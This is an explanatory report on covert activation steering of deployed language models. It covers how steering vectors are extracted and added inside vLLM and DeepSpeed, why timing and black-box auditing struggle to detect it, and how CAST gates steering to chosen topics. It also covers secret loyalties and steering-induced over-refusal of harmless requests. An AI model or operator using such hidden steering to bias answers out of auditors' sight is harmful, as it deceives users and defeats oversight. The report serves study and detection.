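# Covert activation steering in production language models: how it works and whether it can be detected

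## What activation steering is, and what makes it covert

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing the numbers it computes while it writes an answer. It does not change the model's weights, which are the values learned in training, or the prompt, which is the text the model receives. Researchers first made such edits to study how models work, and in recent years they have also used them to control models. Steering is covert when someone with a stake in the answer does not know about it. That person may be the user, an auditor who tests the product, or even the company that built the model.

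### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Most current models are transformers, which compute these probabilities in a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

A language model computes with weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user. Activations are the intermediate results that the model computes for each token of each conversation.

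For each token, the model carries a vector (a list of numbers) through all its layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and treat it as a communication channel between layers. It begins as an embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

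The stream may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Layers pass information on by adding to the stream, so whoever controls the software that runs the model can add to it too, and the later layers will process the addition along with everything else.

### The operation, and where the vector comes from

The basic operation fits on one line:

h ← h + αv

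Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, which has the same number of dimensions as h, and α is the steering strength. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes a set of steering tools for the Qwen models, uses the same formula, in which a positive α amplifies whatever v represents and a negative α suppresses it.

The usual way to find v is contrastive extraction. Researchers collect examples that show a behaviour and examples that show its opposite, run both through the model, record the activations at one layer and subtract one average from the other. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, built vectors for sentiment, topic, toxicity and readability in this way, using 100 contrasting samples for each. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each sample. In symbols, with N pairs of examples x⁺ and x⁻ and activations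 a:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)]

Suppose a model's residual stream holds only three numbers, and we want to make its tone warmer. Two warmly worded examples give the activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), which average (4, 1, 1). Two coldly worded examples give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), which average (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the cold average from the warm one gives v = (3, −1, 0). The third number takes the values 2 and 0 in both groups, so it is unrelated to tone, and the subtraction cancels it.

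Suppose the model is partway through a new reply, with h = (2, 2, 5). At α = 1 the stream becomes (5, 1, 5). At α = −1 it becomes (−1, 3, 5), which lies on the cold side. Suppose also that the model is choosing between "lovely" and "adequate", and that the first number minus the second gives the natural logarithm of the odds of "lovely" over "adequate". Without steering the difference is 0, and each word has a 50% chance. At α = 1 the difference is 4, and "lovely" has a 98% chance. At α = 0.1 the difference is 0.4, and "lovely" has a 60% chance. Real models have many layers between the edit and the choice of word, and those layers respond less neatly. Still, the example illustrates why weak steering is hard to catch. It changes how often a word appears, but the unsteered model could also have written any single reply.

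The same α can mean very different doses in two studies, depending on how long v is and where the software adds it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) rescaled its vector to length 1 and added it at layer 40 for every token. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can notice steering, left its vectors at the length the subtraction produced and added them only at the last token of the prompt. The toy vector above has length 3.2, so α = 1 would shift an activation 3.2 times as far without rescaling as with it.

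### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known case of steering comes from research that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published in May 2024, which found directions by another method. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in production. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of "features", each with its own direction d and a number f for how strongly it is present. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and in each autoencoder fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. One of the 34 million responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures.

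Feature clamping fixes f at a chosen value c, which moves the residual stream by (c − f)d. On text unrelated to bridges, f is zero, so clamping is the same as ordinary steering with α = c. Where the feature is already active, the push is smaller. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the model began to identify itself as the bridge when the bridge feature was clamped to ten times its maximum. According to Anthropic, the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

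Anthropic then let the public talk to a steered model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announcement, the model would answer a question about how to spend $10 by recommending driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When the programmer Simon Willison (2024) asked it for pet pelican names, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The steering was obvious, and Anthropic did not try to hide it. Users had to click a bridge logo to reach the model, and a chat log saved by riceissa (2024), *golden gate claude, round 1*, includes a notice that called the model experimental and warned against expecting reasonable responses.

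A less famous experiment in the same research is more relevant to covert use. The team found a feature that responds to errors in computer code and clamped it to three times its maximum while the model read a correct program. The model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. This is harder to recognize as steering than a chatbot claiming to be a bridge, because unsteered models make similar mistakes.

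### Steering beside other ways of changing a model

Activation steering is newer than several other ways to change a deployed model's behavior. A hidden prompt adds text that the user does not see. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples. An output filter checks the finished text and blocks or replaces it. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing where a path across it starts, and steering to deflecting the path along the way.

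| Method | What it changes | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt | The input | Readable text in the prompt logs, which the model may also repeat to a user |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | A new weights file that no longer matches the original, plus training data and logs |
| Output filter | The finished text, or whether it goes out | Entries in the filter's log, and often a refusal or notice that the user sees |
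| Activation steering | The activations, during the run | A vector, a value for α and the code that adds them; weights and prompt logs stay the same |

Steering and prompting are less distinct than the table suggests. Any prompt also changes the activations, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that prompting is itself a kind of activation steering that pushes the activations differently at each token. But an inspector who finds a secret prompt can read what it asks for, while a steering vector is just a list of numbers. The vector is also small. At two bytes each, 10,000 numbers take up 20 kilobytes, while a model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

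A filter can leave a much clearer record if its owner wants one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, describes what happens when one of the model's topic classifiers fires. In the apps, an older model answers and the user learns which one. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have opted in to an automatic switch, which the response then records. Steering produces no such notice unless someone decides to add one.

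Steering is also easy to undo, because removing the vector immediately restores the original model. Ostermann and colleagues count this as a strength, along with the option of steering only under certain conditions, such as when a prompt is on a particular topic. They also warn that steering complicates attribution and accountability in deployed systems, because operators can apply it dynamically without updating any weights. A fine-tuned model can still be examined a week later, but the only record of a vector used for one afternoon may be the logs the operator chose to keep.

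### Who steers, and who knows

The same steering operation can be used in three different situations. In the first, a company steers its model and says so, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude. Outsiders may still want to check that the disclosure is complete, but they know what to look for.

A company may also steer its own model without telling outsiders, even though its engineers know about the steering and its systems hold the vector. Fable 5 first shipped with a partly disclosed safeguard. The original system card, in the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, stated that the model would be less effective on requests about building frontier language models, through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", and that users would not be able to see this. Anyone who had read the card knew the policy, but no one could tell from an answer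 whether it had been applied. Two days later, a revised card replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to another model.

An insider, or a hosting firm that runs someone else's model, may also steer it without the company's knowledge. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, defines integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour. Quiet steering by the company is secret but authorised, while an insider's is both secret and unauthorised. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a related danger in which models advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. It notes that researchers can already train proof-of-concept versions into open-weight models,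 and that these evade auditors who see only outputs. Those loyalties are stored in the weights, whereas steering could in principle produce a similar bias without changing the weights file, so comparing the file with the original would not reveal it.

### Who might look, and what they can see

Users have the least evidence to work with, because they see only a handful of replies and usually have no unsteered copy of the model for comparison. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Jonathon Ready (2026) argues that when the model gives bad advice, a customer cannot tell whether the model was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden restriction has taken effect.

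An outside auditor may have the same black-box access, meaning they can only send prompts and read outputs, but they can send thousands of prompts and count how often a word appears. In the toy case above, telling a 60% chance of "lovely" from a 50% one takes roughly 200 replies if the auditor knows the normal rate exactly, and nearly 400 from each model if the auditor has to sample the normal rate as well. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the chances the model gave to its tokens. With those, a single query on each model would expose the shift. Either way, the auditor needs a baseline, a record of how the unsteered model behaves. *From Behavior to Mechanism* ran its own model at α = 0 partly to measure whether the same weights behaved differently on another serving system. An auditor who skips that step could mistake a software difference for steering.

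The model itself might also be able to detect steering. It has no access to the configuration of the servers it runs on, but its later layers process the altered residual stream, so information about the edit is in principle available to them. *Steering Awareness* is one attempt to test whether that information ever reaches the model's answers, so that it could report the steering when asked.

An internal inspector, such as a security engineer at the company, can examine the most. The inspector can compare the weights file with the original, read the serving code and its settings, search the logs, and attach hooks (code that records a layer's activations as the model runs). These checks work only on machines the inspector can access. If a hosting firm steers the model on its own servers, the company that built the model has only black-box access to that copy.

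An inspector who finds a steering vector could misjudge its purpose by testing it at the wrong strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. This contradicts the common view that a direction stands for one concept and α only sets its intensity. Hewitt optimised the vector for this purpose, so the result does not show that vectors from contrastive extraction behave the same way.

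## How steering is built into a serving engine

When a researcher runs one prompt through a model on one machine, the steering step h ← h + αv takes one line of code. A live product runs its model inside a serving engine, which answers many users at once on graphics processors (GPUs). The engine uses several shortcuts to run faster, and each one makes the steering step harder to add. Working around them takes effort, which limits who could steer a product, and adds time, which affects whether anyone outside might notice.

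Most of the public work concerns vLLM, a popular open-source engine. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* lists continuous batching, prefix caching and serving across many GPUs among its main features, and steering has to work with all of them. Three public tools add steering to vLLM: EasySteer from Zhejiang University, vLLM Hook from IBM Research, and vLLM-Lens from Alan Cooney, a developer who publishes it through a UK government GitHub account. A team at the Stevens Institute of Technology built a steering system on another engine, DeepSpeed, for models too large for one GPU.

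### Finding one user's tokens in a shared batch

The serving engine vLLM handles a request in two phases, as *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) describes. In prefill, it processes the prompt and stores some results for each token. At each step of decode, it reads the stored results and generates one token. Every step is one forward pass through the model and covers all the requests in the current batch, whichever phase they are in.

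Engines batch requests because the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory at every step, even if the step produces a single token. Batching spreads that read over many requests, as *GAUSS* (2026), a paper on simulating serving systems, explains. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one Nvidia A6000 GPU. Unsteered vLLM produced about 68 tokens per second when it took one request at a time and about 7,560 when it batched them. Under continuous batching, finished requests leave and new ones join between steps, so the make-up of the batch keeps changing.

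A hook receives the activations of many users in one array. Suppose user A has just sent a six-token prompt, while users B and C are partway through their answers. In the next step, the array has one row per token: six for A, one for B and one for C. A hook that adds v to the whole array steers all three users. To steer C alone, it must change only row 8. One step later, A has moved on to decode and takes up one row, so C's token is in row 3.

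The *vLLM-lens* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes this bookkeeping as a core challenge. The plugin uses the request boundaries and request IDs that vLLM already records to apply each operation only to the matching rows. Some methods steer only certain tokens within a request. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortens the reasoning of Qwen3 reasoning models by adding a vector only at paragraph breaks, and on the smallest model only at those from the 256th generated token onward.

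Different users may also need different vectors. Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *PreFT*, tested this at scale with small adapters, as if each one held a single user's preferences. Their edit to the residual stream is

h ← h + Bᵀ(Ah + b)

where the matrices A and B and the vector b normally come from training. With A at zero, the edit adds the same vector Bᵀb to every token, which is ordinary steering. The team served 512 adapters from one engine and kept at most 32 of them on the GPU at a time. In a smaller test, with Llama-3.1-8B on one Nvidia H100, 32 adapters left throughput close to the unmodified engine's 3,606 tokens per second. These adapters acted only on the prompt, which is cheaper than acting on every generated token, and the team filled them with random numbers because it was measuring speed. Still, the result suggests that an operator could give hundreds of users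 their own steering without slowing the service much.

### Why engines do not expose activations

Steering takes special tools because stock vLLM doesn't normally let operators read activations and gives them no way to change activations during a run. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an engine can serve a model much more cheaply if it disables features that developers used while building the model.

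Memory is a large part of the overhead. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that serving systems aggressively reuse the memory that holds intermediate results and budget the rest tightly for batching and stored attention values. Code that keeps activations takes up memory needed for these purposes. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, give the example of a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers. Recording one kind of activation at every layer for a 1,500-token answer takes about 2 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times the size of a steering vector. Changing activations therefore takes far less memory than recording them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check later what happened.

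vLLM does have one built-in route for reading activations. It is a side effect of a speed-up technique, speculative decoding, and it requires the operator to load a small extra model. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, slides for an exhibition session at the ICML conference, surveyed more than 600 AI papers and scored that route at 12% for "programmability", against 100% for their own tool.

### Stored attention values

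During prefill, each layer computes two vectors per token from the residual stream, a key and a value, and the engine stores them in the KV cache. When the model writes a new token, each layer uses the stored vectors to attend to earlier tokens, so the engine does not have to process the whole conversation again at every step.

Steering can affect later tokens even after the hook stops acting. If a hook adds v to the prompt tokens after layer 20, the keys and values change from layer 21 onward, and attention at every later token uses the changed ones. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tested how well this effect lasts by training adapters on Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions. The model's average score on a set of benchmarks rose from about 14 to between 48 and 51 with activation adapters that edited only the prompt, and to between 46 and 53 with those that edited every token. On very long pieces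 of writing, the prompt-only activation edits did not maintain the trained behaviour as well.

The cache causes more trouble when requests share it. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. With prefix caching, the engine stores the keys and values for that text once and reuses them in later requests. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* documentation calls this "almost a free lunch" because it does not change the model's outputs. But the outputs stay the same only if every request would have computed the same keys and values, and steering can make them differ.

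vLLM stores the cache in blocks. It identifies each block by its tokens, the tokens before them and a few extras, such as the ID of a fine-tuned adapter or a fingerprint of an attached image. The documentation does not list a steering vector among the extras. Suppose a product opens every conversation with the same 1,000 tokens. If an unsteered request arrives first, a steered request that follows will skip prefill for those tokens, and the hook will never act on them. If the steered request arrives first, the unsteered one inherits keys and values that steering has altered, and its user gets a partly steered answer. The engine reports no error in either case.

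Steering only the generated tokens does not solve this, because vLLM also caches full blocks of generated text, and that text becomes part of the prompt in the next turn of a conversation. vLLM can separate requests with a value called a cache salt, so that only requests with the same salt share blocks. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues turned prefix caching off for their benchmarks. An operator who steers every request in the same way from the moment the engine starts avoids the problem, which arises when steered and unsteered requests run side by side, as they do under conditional steering. Sharing cached blocks could also mislead a tester who compares steered and unsteered answers on one engine, because the baseline might contain some steering.

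### Compiled graphs that skip the hook

When a model runs on a GPU, the computer's main processor, the CPU, launches each operation. PyTorch, the library in which developers write most models, launches operations one at a time in eager mode and runs Python code between them. The launches take time, so Nvidia offers CUDA graphs, which let an engine record the whole sequence once and have the GPU replay it.

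In *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026), recording one forward pass of a 64-layer model cut the CPU's launch time from 19.4 to 10.0 milliseconds without changing the output. The model was a diffusion language model, which fills in many tokens at once, so the figure gives only a rough idea of what vLLM gains.

An ordinary PyTorch hook is a Python function that runs when a layer finishes. No Python runs between layers during a replay, so the hook does not run. According to Ko and colleagues, such hooks work only in eager mode. A recording also fixes one path through the code, as xLLM's *Graph Mode Design* explains for another engine. A replay cannot take a different branch for a different user, and its data must be at the same memory addresses as before. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues describe two ways a naive edit can fail in vLLM. It can break the compilation, or it can be recorded and then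 produce stale results because the graph still points to data that the software has deleted.

An operator can switch the CUDA graphs off and accept a slower engine, but some engines offer a compromise. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes a "breakable" mode that allows eager steps between recorded stretches in SGLang, a competitor to vLLM. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* documentation describes graphs that build on compiling the model in pieces.

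The other solution, used by both vLLM Hook v1 and *PreFT*, is to write the steering into the model's code before the engine makes its recording. Before each step, the *PreFT* software writes a mask, a row of numbers that marks which tokens to edit, to a fixed place in memory. The recorded graph reads the mask from there, so it needs no branch. The adapter's numbers also stay at fixed addresses, so when the software overwrites them, the next replay uses the new ones. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues need this for training, where the adapter changes after every update. An operator could use the same property to replace a steering vector, or set it to zero, without restarting the server.

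Inserting code into a model can also change its output slightly, even if the code only reads values, because it stops the compiler from merging neighbouring operations. Yu and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen3 model in vLLM. Reading the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, but reading the attention queries and keys in 16-bit precision did not. So a hook on the residual stream does not necessarily change the output itself, in which case any difference would come from the steering vector.

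### One model on several GPUs

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte H100 GPU can hold. Engines split such models across GPUs in two ways. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs, so only the GPUs that hold the steered layer need the vector. Tensor parallelism splits every layer. Each GPU computes part of the layer's result, and the GPUs add the parts together, so each has the same complete residual stream.

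Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds an identical copy of the activations that a hook steers, so the hook has to add v on every GPU. If it changed only one copy, the next layer would combine mismatched parts. vLLM-Lens therefore steers on all GPUs but reads activations from only one.

Desai and colleagues also built steering into DeepSpeed. They ran five models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on four RTX A6000 GPUs and replaced chosen layers with wrappers that can record activations or add a vector. As they raised the steering strength α, the models' answers to multiple-choice questions moved steadily in the intended direction. Each answer was a single letter, so these results are little evidence of how steering affects long answers. The paper's headline speedup of up to 41 times is for reading activations, not steering, and is measured against an older tool that ran the model again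 for every layer. The paper lists a speed of 21 tokens per second for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the table's caption still contains a reminder to replace dummy values with measured results, so that number may not be a measurement.

### The public tools compared

| Tool | Engine | How it reaches the activations | Where the operator sets the steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Hook v1 | vLLM | Builds steering into the CUDA graphs by default, with ordinary hooks as an eager-mode option | Configuration file, with changes possible per request |
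| EasySteer | vLLM | Wraps every layer when the model loads | Settings attached to each request |
| vLLM-Lens | vLLM | Installs PyTorch hooks when a request first needs them | Extra fields in each request |
| Desai and colleagues' system | DeepSpeed | Replaces chosen layers with wrappers | Layer and strength chosen for the experiment |

IBM's tool, *vLLM.hook*, has changed the most. In version 0, its code replaced part of vLLM's GPU process. Version 1, which IBM described in November 2026, attaches to that process through an extension point that vLLM provides, and it keeps the CUDA graphs. For steering, the configuration file specifies the method, the coefficient (steering strength), the layers and the location of the vector file. The tool's GitHub page includes a steering demonstration that runs from a single script.

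EasySteer has the most options for choosing when and where to steer. It can act on particular tokens or positions, or only in a given context, and it can apply several vectors at once, with rules for resolving conflicts between them. It comes with ready-made vectors for eight areas, including safety, sentiment and personality. In one of Xu and colleagues' demonstrations, a steered model answers that the capital of the UK is Paris. In another, a model that should comfort someone whose dog has died calls the loss a "joyful occasion".

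With vLLM-Lens, the request contains the steering vector itself, along with the layers, scale and positions for applying it. A chatbot user would not see these fields, because the company's software normally builds the engine's request from the user's message. Whoever controls that software decides whether to add them.

### What an operator needs

According to the tools' public documentation, and to papers on steering methods, an operator needs the following:

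- The model's weights, on machines that the operator controls. A customer who reaches a model through a company's API cannot add a vector unless the company offers that option.
- Examples of the behaviour, or a vector that someone else has made. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used up to 1,000 contrasting pairs per task and got similar accuracy with 300 to 500. Processing the pairs for all seven of their tasks took about 15 minutes on one H100 and no more memory than running the model normally. EasySteer can also fetch feature directions from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, which requires no examples at all.
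- A layer, or several. Operators choose it by experiment, and Ko and colleagues note that this work can happen outside vLLM.
- A strength. Feng and colleagues found that the best setting varied widely between tasks. A quick search with 100 examples of one task took about five minutes on an H100.
- Permission to change the serving software. The operator has to install a package on the servers and load the model with it. vLLM-Lens registers itself with vLLM as soon as someone installs it.

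None of this involves training a model. A company can meet every requirement for its own product, and so can a hosting firm that runs an open-weight model. The obstacle for an outsider is getting access to the weights and servers, since the steering itself is easy.

### What steering costs

Xu and colleagues report that EasySteer is 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, two earlier steering libraries that run on Hugging Face's Transformers library instead of a serving engine. All three steered every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model while it wrote batches of answers up to 2,048 tokens long. EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second, pyreft 653 and repeng 317. Most of that advantage comes from vLLM, which without any steering was already 11.6 times as fast as pyreft and 23.9 times as fast as repeng in the same test. When each framework handled one request at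 a time, EasySteer was only 2.0 times as fast as pyreft and 1.6 times as fast as repeng.

For covert use, the more relevant comparison is between steered and unsteered runs on the same software.

| Source | Model and hardware | Unsteered | Steered | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, batched | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one A6000 | 7,563 tokens/s | 7,244 tokens/s, one layer | 4.2% |
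| Same test | Same | 7,563 tokens/s | 7,074 tokens/s, all 28 layers | 6.5% |
| Same test, one request at a time | Same | 67.8 tokens/s | 58.6 tokens/s, one layer | 13.6% |
| Ko and Chen | Phi-3-mini, GPU not stated | 2.672 s | 2.712 s | 1.5% |
| Feng and colleagues, one request at a time | Gemma2-9B, one H100 | 0.45 s per answer | 0.46 to 0.50 s, three methods | 2% to 11% |
| Same paper | Llama-3.3-70B, compressed to 4 bits | 226 s for the test set | 234 s | 3.5% |

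Xu and colleagues used all-zero steering vectors so that steered and unsteered answers would have the same length. Their figures therefore measure the overhead of the steering mechanism but not any effect of steering on answer length.

The figures from Ko and Chen come from version 0 of IBM's tool. The same steering took 25.1 seconds on Hugging Face's library, about nine times as long as on vLLM. Ko and Chen do not say whether the unsteered run used CUDA graphs. If it ran in eager mode, as ordinary hooks require, the 1.5% leaves out the speed lost by giving up the graphs. Their slides also include runtimes from a test of prompt-injection detection on IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, which a reader could mistake for steering results. In that test, plain vLLM took 1.060 seconds, reading the model's attention to detect an attack raised that to 1.072, and asking a language model to check the prompt raised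 it to 1.153.

### Whether response time could reveal steering

Adding the steering vector takes very little computation. A forward pass uses roughly two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations. If the software has already multiplied v by α, adding the vector to a residual stream of 8,192 numbers takes 8,192 additions, or about one for every 17 million operations in the forward pass. Steering all 80 layers would raise the share to about one in 214,000. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, steering one layer adds about one operation for every 3.4 million.

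The slowdowns in the table are thousands of times larger than this, so almost all of the delay must come from the software around the addition, such as the extra launches and the search for the right rows. The EasySteer figures support this explanation. With one request at a time, steering one layer added about 2.3 milliseconds per token, and steering the other 27 as well added only about half a millisecond more. Better engineering can reduce this kind of overhead, and Ko and colleagues report only a small overhead for version 1, which keeps the graphs.

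In a laboratory, careful timing could detect a slowdown of a few percent. Feng and colleagues ran their tests five times, and the time per answer varied by 0.005 to 0.01 seconds between runs. Their own method added about 0.01 seconds, so a tester with both versions on the same idle GPU could find the difference by repeating the test.

A customer or outside auditor would find it much harder to detect steering from response times, because over the internet these also depend on the network, the GPU and the other users in the batch. *GAUSS* notes that a long prompt from one user can stall everyone else's decode steps if the engine runs it in one piece. Suppose response times have a standard deviation of 20% of their average, and steering adds 1.5% to the average. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 2,800 requests to a steered service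 and 2,800 to an unsteered one. Both services would also have to run on the same hardware under the same load, which an outsider usually can't arrange.

Comparing response speed on two topics from the same service would not help much either. Requests in a batch go through each step together, so steering one slows them all by the same amount. If the steering is part of a recorded graph, the addition can run for every token, with a mask that cancels it where the operator does not want it. The gate in conditional steering also takes some computation, but requests in the same batch would share that delay.

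Prefix caching could produce a larger signal. The vLLM documentation warns that outsiders may be able to infer what is in a shared cache by timing responses, and it offers cache salts as a defence. If an operator gave steered requests their own salt, they could not reuse an opening cached by unsteered requests. The opening would have to go through prefill again, and the first token would arrive late. With a long opening, that delay could be far longer than the time needed to add the vector. But ordinary cache misses cause the same kind of delay, and they happen regularly because vLLM discards the least recently used blocks. The delay would also disappear once an earlier steered request had cached the same opening.

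Steering can change response time much more by making the answer longer or shorter. Vitenko's method cut the number of tokens that Qwen3-1.7B generated on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 45.8%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A user could easily detect that difference by timing the responses, but could also find it by comparing the lengths of the answers.

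## How steering is made to switch on only for chosen topics

Plain steering acts on every answer, which is how Golden Gate Claude gave itself away. Conditional steering adds a gate, a test that the software runs before it adds the vector:

h ← h + g·αv

An open gate (g = 1) applies steering at full strength, and a closed gate (g = 0) leaves the residual stream h unchanged. The serving tools already let an operator steer one request in a batch without affecting the others, so the remaining problem is choosing which requests to steer.

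### CAST: a second vector for the topic

The best-known gate is Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and IBM Research introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024; presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025). They observed that different kinds of prompt produce different patterns in a model's activations, so a vector that captures one of those patterns can work as a switch. CAST therefore uses a behaviour vector v, which is an ordinary steering vector, and a condition vector c, which represents the topic.

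Both v and c come from contrasting examples. For v, the team took 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and followed them with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a helpful answer, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. For c, a language model wrote 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 kinds of harm, and the team paired each with a harmless Alpaca instruction.

The team then recorded activations at every layer and computed a separate v and c for each. For v, they averaged the activations over the opening tokens, where refusal and compliance differ. For c, they averaged over the whole prompt. They centred all the activations on their midpoint and applied principal component analysis instead of subtracting one group's average from the other's. This analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most. If the harmful and harmless prompts form two separate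 clusters, that direction runs from one cluster to the other.

The operator still has to choose the layer the gate reads, the threshold θ, and whether the gate opens above or below θ. A search program tries the combinations on the training prompts and keeps the one with the best F1 score, which balances missed prompts against false alarms. Lee and colleagues report that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and that this search takes up most of that time.

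### The test in numbers

The gate's score measures how much of h lies along c. The software first projects h onto c, which keeps only the part of h in c's direction:

proj = ((c·h) / (c·c)) c

It then computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths). A score of 1 means that h lies entirely along c, and 0 means that it has no component along c.

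Suppose c = (1, 0), θ = 0.5, and the gate opens when the score is above θ. One prompt produces h = (3, 4), whose projection onto c is (3, 0). The dot product of h and its projection is 9, and their lengths are 5 and 3, so the score is 9/15 = 0.6 and the gate opens. With α = 1 and v = (−1, 2), the stream becomes (2, 6). Another prompt produces h = (1, 4), whose projection is (1, 0). The dot product is 1 and the lengths are about 4.12 and 1, so the score is about 0.24 and the stream stays at (1, 4).

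The length of h doesn't affect the score, so (30, 40) also scores 0.6. Flipping the sign of the first component doesn't affect it either, because the projection flips too, so (−3, 4) still scores 0.6. Lee and colleagues' software also applies the tanh function to the projection before the comparison, which they found more predictable.

In practice, an operator has to search for the threshold again for each model. The analysis that produces c uses centred activations, but the score uses raw ones, so harmful prompts can score either higher or lower than harmless ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Hermes 2 Pro, the gate used activations from layer 7 and opened when the score fell below 0.048. Useful thresholds for that model lay between 0 and 0.1, while the harmfulness gate for another model, Zephyr, worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who found c on a server without the other settings could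 not work out which prompts it was meant to catch.

CAST runs the test once, while the engine processes the prompt. If the prompt passes, the software adds αv at the chosen layers for every token of the answer. Otherwise the answer stays unsteered, even if it turns to the gated topic halfway through. With prefix caching on, a gate that averages over the prompt would average over only the part that the engine had not cached.

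### What the gate did to refusals

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, and 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca. They had not used any of these prompts to build the vectors. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, plain steering | Harmful, conditional | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, plain steering | Harmless, conditional |
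|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

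Without the gate, steering made most of these models useless. For example, the smallest Qwen refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate it answered, although it listed the European Union as a country. Across the seven models, the gate limited the rise in refusals of harmless requests to 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

Six of the seven models also refused fewer harmful prompts under conditional steering than under plain steering. This can happen because the gate stays closed when it should open, or because it opens and the refusal vector fails to produce a refusal. The results for Hermes 2 Pro roughly separate the two causes. Plain steering made it refuse 441 of the 450 harmful prompts, so the vector nearly always worked, but conditional steering produced only 375 refusals. The gate must therefore have missed at least about 66 prompts, or 15% of the total.

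Real traffic would probably be harder to classify, because the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts. The language model wrote the harmful training prompts as new questions modelled on Sorry-Bench's own, and the harmless prompts came from Alpaca in both training and test. The method isn't limited to refusal, though. Lee and colleagues point out that most steering techniques could be gated in the same way, and for covert use, gating a mild shift in tone or opinion would be more relevant than gating a refusal.

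### Rules made from several topics

Operators can also combine condition vectors into rules. Lee and colleagues rewrote the same everyday prompts to fit five topics (sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice) and extracted a condition vector for each. An operator can then switch steering on when any of several scores passes its threshold, or add refusals on one topic while subtracting the refusal vector to remove them on another. When an operator stacks too many rules, they interfere with each other and the induced refusals become less reliable.

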